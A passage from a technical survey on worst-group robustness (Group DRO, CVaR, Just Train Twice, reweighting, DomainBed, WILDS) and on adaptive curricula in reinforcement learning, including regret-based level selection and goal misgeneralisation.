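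### Minimising the largest group loss

Plain training minimises average error, so it can produce a model that fails on a large part of the data. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives a toy example with two candidate models. The first has an error of 30% on every domain (a source of data, such as a hospital). The second makes no errors on half of the domains and has an error of 50% on the rest. Plain training results in the second model because its average error is 25%, even though its worst-domain error is 20 percentage points higher.

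Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) changes the objective. The developer specifies a set 𝒬 of distributions that the model might meet, and training minimises the largest expected loss over that set:

min over θ of [ max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(θ)] ]

This has the same form as adversarial training, except that the inner maximum is taken over distributions of inputs instead of over changes to a single input.

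If 𝒬 is very broad, the model prepares for test distributions that nobody will ever meet. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore limit it to mixtures of predefined groups. Their method, Group DRO, needs a group label for every training item but none at test time. If group g has expected loss L_g and makes up a share q_g of the mixture, the loss on the mixture is Σ q_g L_g. This sum is largest when the whole mixture consists of the worst group, so the objective becomes

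min over θ of [ max over g of L_g(θ) ]

The obvious algorithm would train on whichever group is currently worst, but an earlier method that picked the worst group at each step proved unstable in some settings. Group DRO moves gradually instead. It keeps a probability for each group, multiplies it by the exponential of the group's loss, and divides by the total so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

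q_g ← q_g exp(η L_g) / Σ_h q_h exp(η L_h)

The step size η controls how fast the probabilities change. With three groups that start out equal and η = 1, one step looks like this:

| Group | Old probability | Loss | exp(loss) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.333 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.333 | 1.3 | 3.67 | 1.22 | 0.56 |

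The weighted loss rises from 0.67 to 0.89, and most of it now comes from group C. If the losses stayed the same, a second step would move the probabilities to 0.08, 0.15 and 0.76. In real training, the model changes between steps. As the model improves on group C, that group's probability grows more slowly, then starts to shrink once the group's loss falls below roughly the weighted average. A smaller η changes the probabilities less at each step. With η = 0.1, the first step would give 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35.

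The program multiplies each example's loss by its group's probability, which on average has the same effect as drawing the groups with those probabilities, so group DRO is a form of adaptive reweighting. It adds less than 5% to the running time of an epoch because the losses are already available, so comparisons over the same number of epochs are close to comparisons at equal compute. Sagawa and colleagues also prove that for convex losses, which have no local minima to get stuck in, the gap from the best possible worst-group loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps, but the losses of deep networks aren't convex.

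### What the guarantee covers

Suppose that after training, the expected loss on every group is at most B. For any mixture of the groups,

Σ q_g L_g ≤ Σ q_g B = B

because the shares add up to 1. If the three groups end up with losses of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the loss stays at or below 0.6 on a website where group C writes 90% of the comments, and on one where it writes none.

The argument uses only the losses on the training groups, so it gives no bound for data that aren't a mixture of those groups. The loss on a fourth group could be 0.3 or 5. The bound also fails if the inputs within a familiar group change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests this case by changing the composition of the smallest group between training and testing. On the original version of CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that models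 classify by hair colour, a method called PDE did slightly better than the paper's own method. PDE's worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% when the smallest group changed.

A developer needs a further assumption to draw conclusions about new sources, such as that the training domains are a random sample from the same population as the future ones. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* works out how many domains are enough under conditions of this kind. Five hospitals are a small sample of all hospitals, and weighting them differently does not make the sample larger.

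Even within the mixtures, a low training loss does not guarantee that the expected loss stays below B, and the program can only measure the training loss. If a group has only a few dozen examples, a network can memorise them all and still fail on new ones.

### Training on the worst fraction

Group labels are often expensive or unavailable. A common alternative is to train on the fraction α of examples with the highest losses, regardless of group. The average loss over that fraction is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). The four items from the first section have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6. For α = 0.5, the CVaR is the average of the two largest losses, 0.9, while the average of all four is 0.5.

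CVaR is another case of DRO. With N training examples, 𝒬 contains every set of sampling probabilities in which no example has more than 1/(αN), which is 1/α times its uniform share. The worst case gives this maximum probability to the examples with the highest losses. No group that makes up at least α of the data can have an average loss above the CVaR, since a group made up of the worst α of the examples would only equal it. This bound covers any group that is large enough, including groups that nobody has thought of and arbitrary collections such as all the mislabelled examples.

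Minimising CVaR directly is awkward. If α = 0.1 and the program draws a batch of 100 examples uniformly, only about ten of them contribute to the gradient, and the formula multiplies each contribution by ten. The result is very noisy. Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, get round this by drawing the hard examples more often. They treat training as a game in which the model tries to lower the loss and a sampler tries to raise it. The sampler is a bandit algorithm, which means that it chooses among many options and observes only the result of the one it chose. Here that result is the loss on the example it has just drawn, so the method never has to score the full training set. Each round has four steps:

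1. The sampler converts its weights, which are all equal at the start, into probabilities of at most 1/(αN).
2. It draws an example, and the model takes a training step on it without an importance-sampling correction.
3. The sampler divides the example's loss by the probability of drawing it. An example with a loss of 0.1 and a 5% chance of selection counts as 2 when the sampler draws it and as 0 otherwise, which averages out at 0.1.
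4. It multiplies the example's weight by the exponential of this estimate times a step size.

The last step has the same form as Group DRO's update, but with single examples instead of groups. The cap in the first step prevents the sampler from using all its draws on one very bad example. To calculate the capped probabilities, the program gives each subset of αN examples a probability proportional to the product of its members' weights, then works out how often each example would appear. A shortcut avoids listing all the subsets.

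Curi and colleagues tested the method on shifts in class frequency, which is subpopulation shift with the classes as groups. They removed training images from CIFAR-10 until some classes were much rarer than others, and left the test set unchanged. With α = 0.1, their sampler did much better than plain training on VGG16 but about the same on ResNet-18. They suggest that ResNet-18 fitted the training set perfectly. In that case the average loss and the loss on the worst tenth are both zero, so there are no high-loss examples for the sampler to emphasise.

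### Why reweighting fades

This problem affects nearly every method in this section. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs while weighting the two classes by ratios from 1:256 to 256:1. The class weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear relationship to the share of test images classified as dogs. For each weighting, Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine random starts, and on a typical test image 82% of the weightings agreed on the label. Networks with the same class weights but different random starts agreed 78% of the time. The vote raises the first figure a little, but changing the relative weight 65,000-fold evidently mattered no more than changing the random seed.

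Part of the explanation is that if a network can reduce every training loss to zero, doing so minimises the weighted sum whatever the weights. But large networks have many such solutions, and the weights could still affect which one training finds.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) shows that reweighting the training inputs does not change the final parameters of a linear model that can fit them all. Suppose a model has three parameters, all starting at zero, and two training inputs, (1, 0, 0) with target 1 and (0, 1, 0) with target 2. Each gradient step adds multiples of the two inputs to the parameters, so the third parameter stays at zero. The other two must be 1 and 2 to fit both targets, so training ends at (1, 2, 0) for any positive weights. A larger weight on the second input only makes the second parameter reach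 2 sooner.

The general proof works the same way. Every step stays within the space spanned by the training inputs, and if these are linearly independent, that space contains exactly one solution that fits them all. The weights can change during training, as they do in Group DRO, as long as each converges to a positive value. Zhai and colleagues extend the proof to very wide networks with a squared loss. They also trained linear models on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using plain training, fixed weights and Group DRO. All three models converged to the same parameters.

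In classification the usual loss never reaches zero, and the parameters of a linear model keep growing, but their direction settles, and so does the boundary between the classes. The boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest training points on either side. Its position depends on where those points are, not on their weights in the loss. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops this result for both fixed and learned weights.

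Removing examples is different because it can take away the points that determine the decision boundary. Byrd and Lipton found that leaving out part of one class had a lasting effect on their networks' predictions, and that weighting the losses to compensate did not undo it.

Reweighting may still have an effect in practice, because the theory assumes a linear or extremely wide model and unlimited training, and the effect took a long time to disappear in the experiments. Developers normally fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but under the most extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle.

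### Regularisation and early stopping

If reweighting loses its effect because the model fits every training example, the natural remedy is to prevent it from fitting them all. Sagawa and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds, a dataset they built so that the background would be a misleading clue. They pasted cut-out photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto pictures of water or land, usually matching the background to the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A classifier that relies on the background can do well on average, but it will fail on waterbirds shown on land.

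They compared default settings with two kinds of regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. One was a penalty on large parameters, up to 10,000 times stronger than usual, and the other was stopping training early. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in per cent. The smallest group in CelebA is blond men.

| Setting | Waterbirds, plain | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, plain | CelebA, Group DRO |
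|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

The CelebA results match the theory. With default settings, plain training and Group DRO both fit the training set and do equally badly on blond men. Regularisation forces the model to make some training errors. Under plain training, these errors fall on the rarest group, where they raise the average loss least, while Group DRO spreads them across groups.

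The advantage looks larger than it should in the second and third rows, because regularisation makes plain training worse. When Sagawa and colleagues searched for the best settings for each method, the figures on Waterbirds were 63.7% for plain training and 91.4% for Group DRO. They were 47.8% and 88.9% on CelebA, and 66.4% and 77.7% on MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. Group DRO lost between 1.4 and 3.5 points of average accuracy.

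Part of the gain on Waterbirds came from adjusting for group size. Under the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. The adjusted method adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples before comparing the groups. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the smallest group, which has 56 images, and 0.03 for the largest, which has 3,498. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

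Zhai and colleagues accept that regularisation can help, but show that it must be strong enough to raise the training loss noticeably. If the training loss still falls below some small ε, the predictions of a wide network under a squared loss differ from those of plain training by at most about √ε, so weighting the training examples has little effect.

Group DRO has also improved accuracy outside images and text. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) tests income prediction under a shift in education levels. Worst-group accuracy was 8% with plain training, 56% with Group DRO, and 61% with an extension of Group DRO. It was only 3% with a version of DRO that ignores the groups and guards against more general shifts, so the improvement depended on the information about groups.

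### Just Train Twice

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) look for the neglected groups without group labels on the training data. Their method first trains an ordinary model for a limited number of epochs, so that it learns the easy clue but doesn't memorise the exceptions. It then collects the training examples this model gets wrong, repeats each one a set number of times in the training set, and trains a second model on the result.

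On Waterbirds, the first model's mistakes included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. This group made up 19.1% of the mistakes but only 1.2% of the training set. The second model's worst-group accuracy was well above that of plain training and of a method that minimises CVaR:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
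| CVaR | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Liu and colleagues replaced each of the misclassified images with a random image from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86%. The method apparently works by changing the balance between groups, and whether the repeated images are hard apparently makes little difference.

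The second experiment made the method more adaptive by recomputing the set of mistakes during the second round of training. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with an update every 50 epochs, 72.1% with one every 20 and 77.1% with one every 10. The CVaR method updates its selection at every step, and the selection was erratic. On the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the highest-loss examples, and at times the selection contained only a fifth of that group. Group DRO also updates constantly, but it averages the loss over a whole group, which gives it a much steadier signal.

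Just Train Twice still needs group labels on a validation set, the data used to choose settings such as the number of epochs. When settings were chosen for average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. The labelled set can be small (119 images were enough on Waterbirds), but someone has to know which groups to label. In the comparison in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), every method still relied on group information to select the final model, including those that trained without it.

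More recent methods can estimate the groups well enough to compete with methods that use the true ones. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports that a new method using estimated groups averaged 72.6% worst-group accuracy on five tabular benchmarks, compared with 71.8% for Group DRO using true groups. The new method reached 73.7% with true groups.

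### Balancing the groups without adaptation

The comparisons so far have been with plain training, so they don't show whether the adaptive part of Group DRO matters. A developer who has group labels could instead draw from every group equally often, without measuring performance. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, along with an even simpler method that cuts every group down to the size of the smallest. For each method on each dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

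| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Equal draws from each group | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Groups cut to equal size | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Plain training does far better here than in the earlier studies, with 85.5% on Waterbirds compared with 60% to 73%. A wider search over settings is probably the main reason. Against this stronger baseline, Just Train Twice has a clear advantage only on CivilComments, and Just Train Twice takes nearly twice as long per epoch.

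Group DRO beats drawing equally from each group by 2.1 points on average, but the whole gain comes from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, both methods average 81.3%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI differs because its misleading clue, a word such as "never" or "nothing" in the second sentence, appears in only a small part of the data, so balancing the groups severely distorts the training set to remove a fairly minor problem. Group DRO can instead adjust the weights according to each group's loss. Sagawa and colleagues had earlier found that equal draws gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8% on MultiNLI, below even plain training.

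Cutting the groups to equal size discards most of the data, yet it did almost as well as Group DRO and took 5 minutes per epoch instead of 39. It was also the only method that hardly needed regularisation. With weak regularisation and no early stopping, its average fell by 1.5 points, compared with 10.3 for Group DRO and 12 for drawing equally from each group. This fits the theory of reweighting, since drawing equally changes how often each example is used but doesn't remove any examples.

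The base model can matter as much as the sampling. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) reports worst-group results on nine datasets for plain training with two base networks. The average is 60.0% with the standard network and 67.7% with a stronger one. This gain is larger than any method in the table above achieves over plain training.

*Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) chooses the mix of groups in the training data to raise the average of the group accuracies, which is smoother and easier to optimise than worst-group accuracy. In its experiments, worst-group accuracy also improved.

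### Tests on new sources

None of these datasets tests a model on a group that was missing from training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports a large test of this kind. Its test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs and cartoons. For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all but one domain, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every domain. They compared nine algorithms, tried 20 random combinations of settings for each, and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

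Plain training on the pooled domains averaged 67.0% accuracy on the unseen ones, and Group DRO averaged 65.5%. No algorithm beat plain training by more than one point. Most of Group DRO's deficit came from the largest dataset, DomainNet, where it scored 33.7% against plain training's 41.2%. On the other six datasets, the gap averaged 0.4 points. One possible cause is a training domain that is inherently difficult. Its loss stays high no matter how much the model trains on it, so Group DRO keeps adding weight to it at the expense of domains that might be more useful.

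Choosing settings is difficult because the developer has no data from the test domain. For the figures above, settings were chosen using held-out images from the training domains. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz instead chose them by holding out one training domain at a time, plain training scored 63.8% and Group DRO 61.8%. When they used the test domain itself, which a developer could not do in practice, plain training still scored higher, at 68.9% compared with 68.4%.

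*WILDS* adds more realistic shifts and includes both kinds. Each dataset has its own measure of performance, and higher is always better.

| Dataset | What changes at test time | Plain training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | New wildlife cameras | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | New batches of lab experiments | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | New molecular structures | 27.2 | 22.4 |
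| GlobalWheat | Wheat fields in new countries | 51.2 | 47.9 |
| CivilComments | Proportions of demographic groups | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 32.3 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | New countries, worse of urban and rural | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | New reviewers, 10th percentile | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | New code repositories | 67.9 | 65.9 |

Group DRO wins on one of ten datasets, the only one that involves subpopulation shift alone. Some of its losses are too small to mean much. On Camelyon17, for example, results for the same method vary by six or seven points between runs. The losses on wildlife cameras, lab experiments and molecules are much too large to be noise.

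We would expect this pattern from the guarantee. The CivilComments training set includes comments about a minority religion, so giving them more weight prepares the model for that part of the test. But images from a new camera aren't a mixture of images from the old ones, and the old camera with the highest loss may just take bad pictures. Even the success on CivilComments doesn't depend on adaptation, since sampling groups equally did slightly better there than Group DRO in the study by Idrissi and colleagues.

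Later work has not overturned the result on new sources. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits DomainBed with turning the field's attention to rigorous evaluation. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a 2025 study in which ERM++, a better-tuned version of plain training, outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed. It also reports that plain training is provably not the best choice when the same input calls for different answers in different domains. The remedy there is to give the model information about the domain so that it can adapt its predictions, rather than to change how often each domain appears in training.

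### Hard examples and adversarial questions

Hard-example mining works with individual examples, and it can disappoint partly because "hard" examples are of very different kinds. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) separates these kinds by recording the probability that a language model gives to the correct answer in each epoch, then computing each training example's mean and standard deviation across epochs. Some invented figures show the three resulting types.

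| Type | Probability of the correct answer over four epochs | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Ambiguous | 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Hard to learn | 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

In the study's four datasets, the hard-to-learn examples, which a loss-based sampler would favour, were often errors in the data. The ambiguous examples were useful for high performance, and the easy ones helped training to work at all. Making these maps requires a complete training run, so using them to choose data for a second run takes about as much compute as Just Train Twice.

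Developers can also collect new hard examples from people. In adversarial data collection, workers write questions while a model tries to answer them, and they aim for questions it gets wrong. Developers hope that a model trained on these questions will rely less on superficial patterns. Comparing existing datasets can't test this, because adversarial and ordinary questions usually come from different workers and texts.

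*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a large study that randomly assigned workers to write questions either against a model or in the usual way, then trained a variety of models on the results. The models trained on adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets, so questions that fool different models evidently have something in common. But these models usually did worse on a diverse collection of question sets from other sources.

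## How do adaptive curricula work in reinforcement learning, and do they prepare agents for new environments?

Adaptive sampling has worked better in reinforcement learning than in the tests on new hospitals and cameras, largely because a simulator can produce new training environments on demand. Choosing environments based on the agent's performance has helped agents on levels they had never seen, and in some experiments it has stopped them from learning the wrong goal. The gains are much smaller when the tasks come from a fixed pool.

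A reinforcement learning agent learns by acting. Its policy, usually a neural network, chooses an action for each observation, and some actions earn a reward. The return is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

A reinforcement learning agent's training data depend on its own behaviour, whereas an image classifier receives the same photographs whatever its parameters are. If the only reward in a maze is at the exit and the agent never gets past the first room, every episode ends with a return of zero and provides almost no learning signal. Once the agent has mastered the maze, further episodes are nearly identical successes and also teach it little. Mazes of intermediate difficulty are the most useful for training, and which mazes those are changes as the agent improves.

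Most experiments use procedurally generated environments, in which a program turns a number into a level, such as a maze with its own walls, start and goal. The standard method, domain randomisation, is the counterpart of uniform sampling and draws levels at random from a fixed distribution.

### Prioritized Level Replay

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, keep the level generator as it is and change only how often the agent returns to each level. Their method, PLR, works as follows:

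1. After each episode, the program scores the level by how badly the agent predicted its own return.
2. It ranks all the levels played so far by score and turns the ranks into probabilities.
3. It mixes in a second set of probabilities that favours levels the agent has not played recently, because their scores are out of date.
4. It then either replays a level drawn from this mixture or picks a new one. With a fixed training set, the chance of a replay equals the share of levels already played.

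The score uses the agent's value function V(s), which predicts the return from state s onwards. If the agent receives reward rₜ and moves to the next state, the prediction error is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. For each time step, the program adds up the current and later errors, giving less weight to the later ones, and takes the absolute value. The score is the average over the episode. A level the agent always fails should score low, because the value function learns to expect failure, and so should a mastered level. Levels the agent has just begun to solve should score high. The training algorithm already computes these errors, so scoring adds little work.

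The probability of replaying level i is

P(i) = (1 − ρ) × rankᵢ^(−1/β) / Σⱼ rankⱼ^(−1/β) + ρ × ageᵢ / Σⱼ ageⱼ

where age is the number of episodes since the level was last in use, ρ sets the share given to old levels, and a smaller β favours the top ranks more strongly. The table works this out for four invented levels with ρ = 0.1.

| Level | Score | Age | Probability, β = 1 | Probability, β = 0.1 |
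|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 2 | 0.434 | 0.901 |
| B | 0.5 | 10 | 0.226 | 0.011 |
| C | 0.3 | 30 | 0.174 | 0.030 |
| D | 0.1 | 58 | 0.166 | 0.058 |

Jiang and colleagues used β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1 in their main experiments. With these settings, the program almost always replays the top-scoring level and occasionally revisits old ones. The top level changes because every replay updates its score. Test performance improved only when the program used both scores and ages.

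Jiang and colleagues tested PLR mainly on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with generated levels. They trained agents on 200 levels of each game for 25 million steps, then tested them on unseen levels. PLR's test returns were on average 28% higher than those of uniform sampling, with statistically significant gains on 10 of the 16 games. A few games account for most of the average gain. In BigFish the return rose from 3.7 to 10.9, which contributes 12 of the 28 percentage points, while the median gain across the games was about 9%. A method that alters the agent's images during training raised test returns by 30% on its own and by 76% when combined with PLR.

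In two maze environments, PLR moved towards harder levels over time without any information about their difficulty. With 6,000 training levels, it did better on new levels than uniform sampling did with access to all of the roughly 4 billion levels. These results are strong, but the test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so they correspond to ordinary test data rather than data from a new source.

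### Regret and PAIRED

If a designer tries to make an agent robust by training it on the levels where its return is lowest, the agent will train on levels nobody could solve, such as a maze with a walled-off exit, because those give the lowest returns. Group DRO can have a similar problem when a training domain is inherently difficult.

Regret avoids this by comparing the agent's return with the best achievable one. For a policy π on a level with settings θ,

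regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ)

where U is the expected return. An unsolvable maze has a regret of zero because the best policy gets nothing either. A maze where the agent gets 0.1 and the best policy gets 0.9 has a regret of 0.8.

The best achievable return is usually unknown. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimate it with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks together: the protagonist, which is the agent they want to keep, an antagonist, and an adversary that designs the levels. In each round:

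1. The adversary builds a level, for example by placing the start, the goal and then the walls of a maze.
2. Both agents play the level several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. It trains the adversary and the antagonist to raise this number and the protagonist to lower it.

The adversary gains nothing from an impossible maze, because both agents fail. If faster solutions earn more reward, it gains most from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. As the protagonist learns the easy mazes, the adversary has to build harder ones. Reducible loss also uses a second model to discount examples that cannot be learnt.

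PAIRED comes with a guarantee. Suppose training reaches an equilibrium in which the protagonist cannot lower the regret by changing its policy, and the adversary and antagonist cannot raise it even by changing together. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist then has a minimax-regret policy, one that achieves

min over π of [ max over θ of regret(π, θ) ]

They also prove that if some policy succeeds on every solvable level, a minimax-regret policy does too, provided the rewards for success and failure are far enough apart. This guarantee is stronger than Group DRO's in one respect, because it covers every level the adversary could build, including those the agent never played. But training is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium, and the guarantee does not cover levels the adversary cannot build.

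In the experiments, agents trained on generated levels and were then tested on mazes designed by people. All the methods did well on the simplest layouts. On two harder ones, called Labyrinth and Maze, PAIRED's agents did best but still failed most trials, reaching the goal in 40% and 18% of them. Agents trained against an adversary that minimised their return managed 10% and 0%, and those trained with domain randomisation never succeeded. PAIRED also required training two extra networks.

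Later methods combine regret with replay. According to *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), the original PLR has no robustness guarantee, but a modified version called robust PLR can have one at equilibrium. Robust PLR trains the agent only on replayed levels and uses newly generated levels only to estimate regret. ACCEL also makes small random edits to high-scoring levels, so it can explore variations that the generator has not produced.

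### Estimated regret and the p(1−p) score

Robust PLR and ACCEL usually have no second agent, so they estimate regret from the agent's own performance. One common estimate takes the highest return the agent has achieved on a level and subtracts the value function's predictions. Another averages the positive prediction errors. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested both estimates on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, spread evenly from levels the agent never solved to levels it always solved.

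The first estimate did not correlate with how much the agent could still learn from a level. It rose slightly with the success rate, although true regret on a solvable level should fall as the agent succeeds more often. The second was weakly related to learning potential, but so noisy that it often gave high priority to levels the agent had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function causes these problems. The robot sees only part of its surroundings, which makes its return hard to predict.

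They propose a simpler score, p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts in which the agent solves the level. The first factor is the chance of a success to learn from, and the second is the room for improvement. The product is also the variance of a result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If success earns 1 and failure 0, and a perfect policy could always solve the level, the scores compare as follows:

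| Success rate p | p(1 − p) | True regret, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

A level with p = 0.5 scores nearly three times as high as one with p = 0.9. The score differs most from regret at the top of the table. A solvable level that the agent has never solved has the highest possible regret, but p(1 − p) is zero until the agent succeeds at least once. The score therefore measures what the agent is ready to learn and gives no worst-case guarantee.

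Rutherford and colleagues' method works well in practice. By default, it tries the agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores, and draws half of each training batch from them. To test robustness, they generated 10,000 solvable levels, found those on which each agent did worst, and ran that agent on them again. This test is based on the conditional value at risk from the previous section.

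On single-robot navigation, all the methods had similar average success rates over the full set of levels, but the new method did better on the worst ones. It also did better on the worst levels of a standard maze task, although most methods did about equally well on mazes designed by hand. In the navigation comparison, the new method got fewer training updates to offset the time it spent on scoring, so computing time was roughly equal.

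Rutherford and colleagues also ran a version that used the true regret, 1 − p, and sampled only solvable levels. It matched their own method, so the weakness lay in the regret estimates, not in using regret to select levels. Without the solvability filter, the same score did badly because it favoured impossible levels.

### Learning the wrong goal

An agent can be skilled in a new environment and still pursue the wrong goal there. Suppose a mouse in a maze gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner. An agent that heads for that corner will do almost perfectly in training. If the cheese then moves and the agent still runs competently to the corner, researchers call the failure goal misgeneralisation. The corner is a proxy goal, and levels where the cheese is elsewhere are distinguishing levels, because the agent loses reward by following the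 proxy only in those levels. They play the same role as the rare photographs of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary training can miss the problem. If returns run from 0 to 1 and 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, an agent that ignores the cheese loses at most 0.01 of average return. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore end with this agent. Under minimax regret, the adversary would choose only distinguishing levels, and the agent's regret would be large. A policy within 0.01 of the minimax-regret optimum loses at most 0.01 under any mixture of levels in the space.

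They built three environments on a 15-by-15 grid to test whether real methods come close to this ideal. The last column shows roughly how common distinguishing levels had to be before domain randomisation produced agents with the intended goal.

| Environment | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese away from the corner | 10% |
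| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish instead of the cheese | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys beyond those needed to open chests | Many keys and few chests | 10% |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with further runs at 0% and 100%. They compared domain randomisation with two regret-based methods, robust PLR and ACCEL, then tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels. They ran each regret-based method with two estimates of the best achievable return. One was the highest return the agent had achieved so far on the level. The other was the exact value, which a program computed by solving the level, though this is rarely possible outside toy environments.

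In most cases, the regret-based methods found the rare levels and trained on them far more often than the generator produced them. All of them learned the intended goal in Cheese in the Corner when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with even fewer. ACCEL with exact regret was the most robust method, and it remained robust in all three environments at every share above zero, including 1 in 100,000. Training for much longer made domain randomisation only slightly more robust in Cheese on a Dish, which suggests that extra computation cannot easily replace selecting levels.

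The results with estimated regret were less consistent. Each method failed when the share of distinguishing levels was too low, and robust PLR could only replay distinguishing levels that the generator had already produced. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation. Chests are scarce in that game's distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely gets a high return by chance. The method therefore underestimates the best achievable return, and with it the regret, so it skips the levels the agent needs.

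None of this helps if the program cannot reach distinguishing levels. The edits in the main ACCEL experiments never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could, ACCEL was able to prevent the failure even though the original generator produced none. The experiment also depends on the reward being correct in the rare levels. If the designer forgot about cheese outside the corner and the reward there is wrong, training on those levels more often would reinforce the mistake.

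### Dynamic sampling for language models

Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems, where each prompt plays the part of a level. GRPO, the algorithm from the first section that compares several answers to the same prompt, calculates an advantage for each answer. With reward rᵢ for answer i, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

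Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a prompt's answers are all correct or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the program treats the advantages as zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

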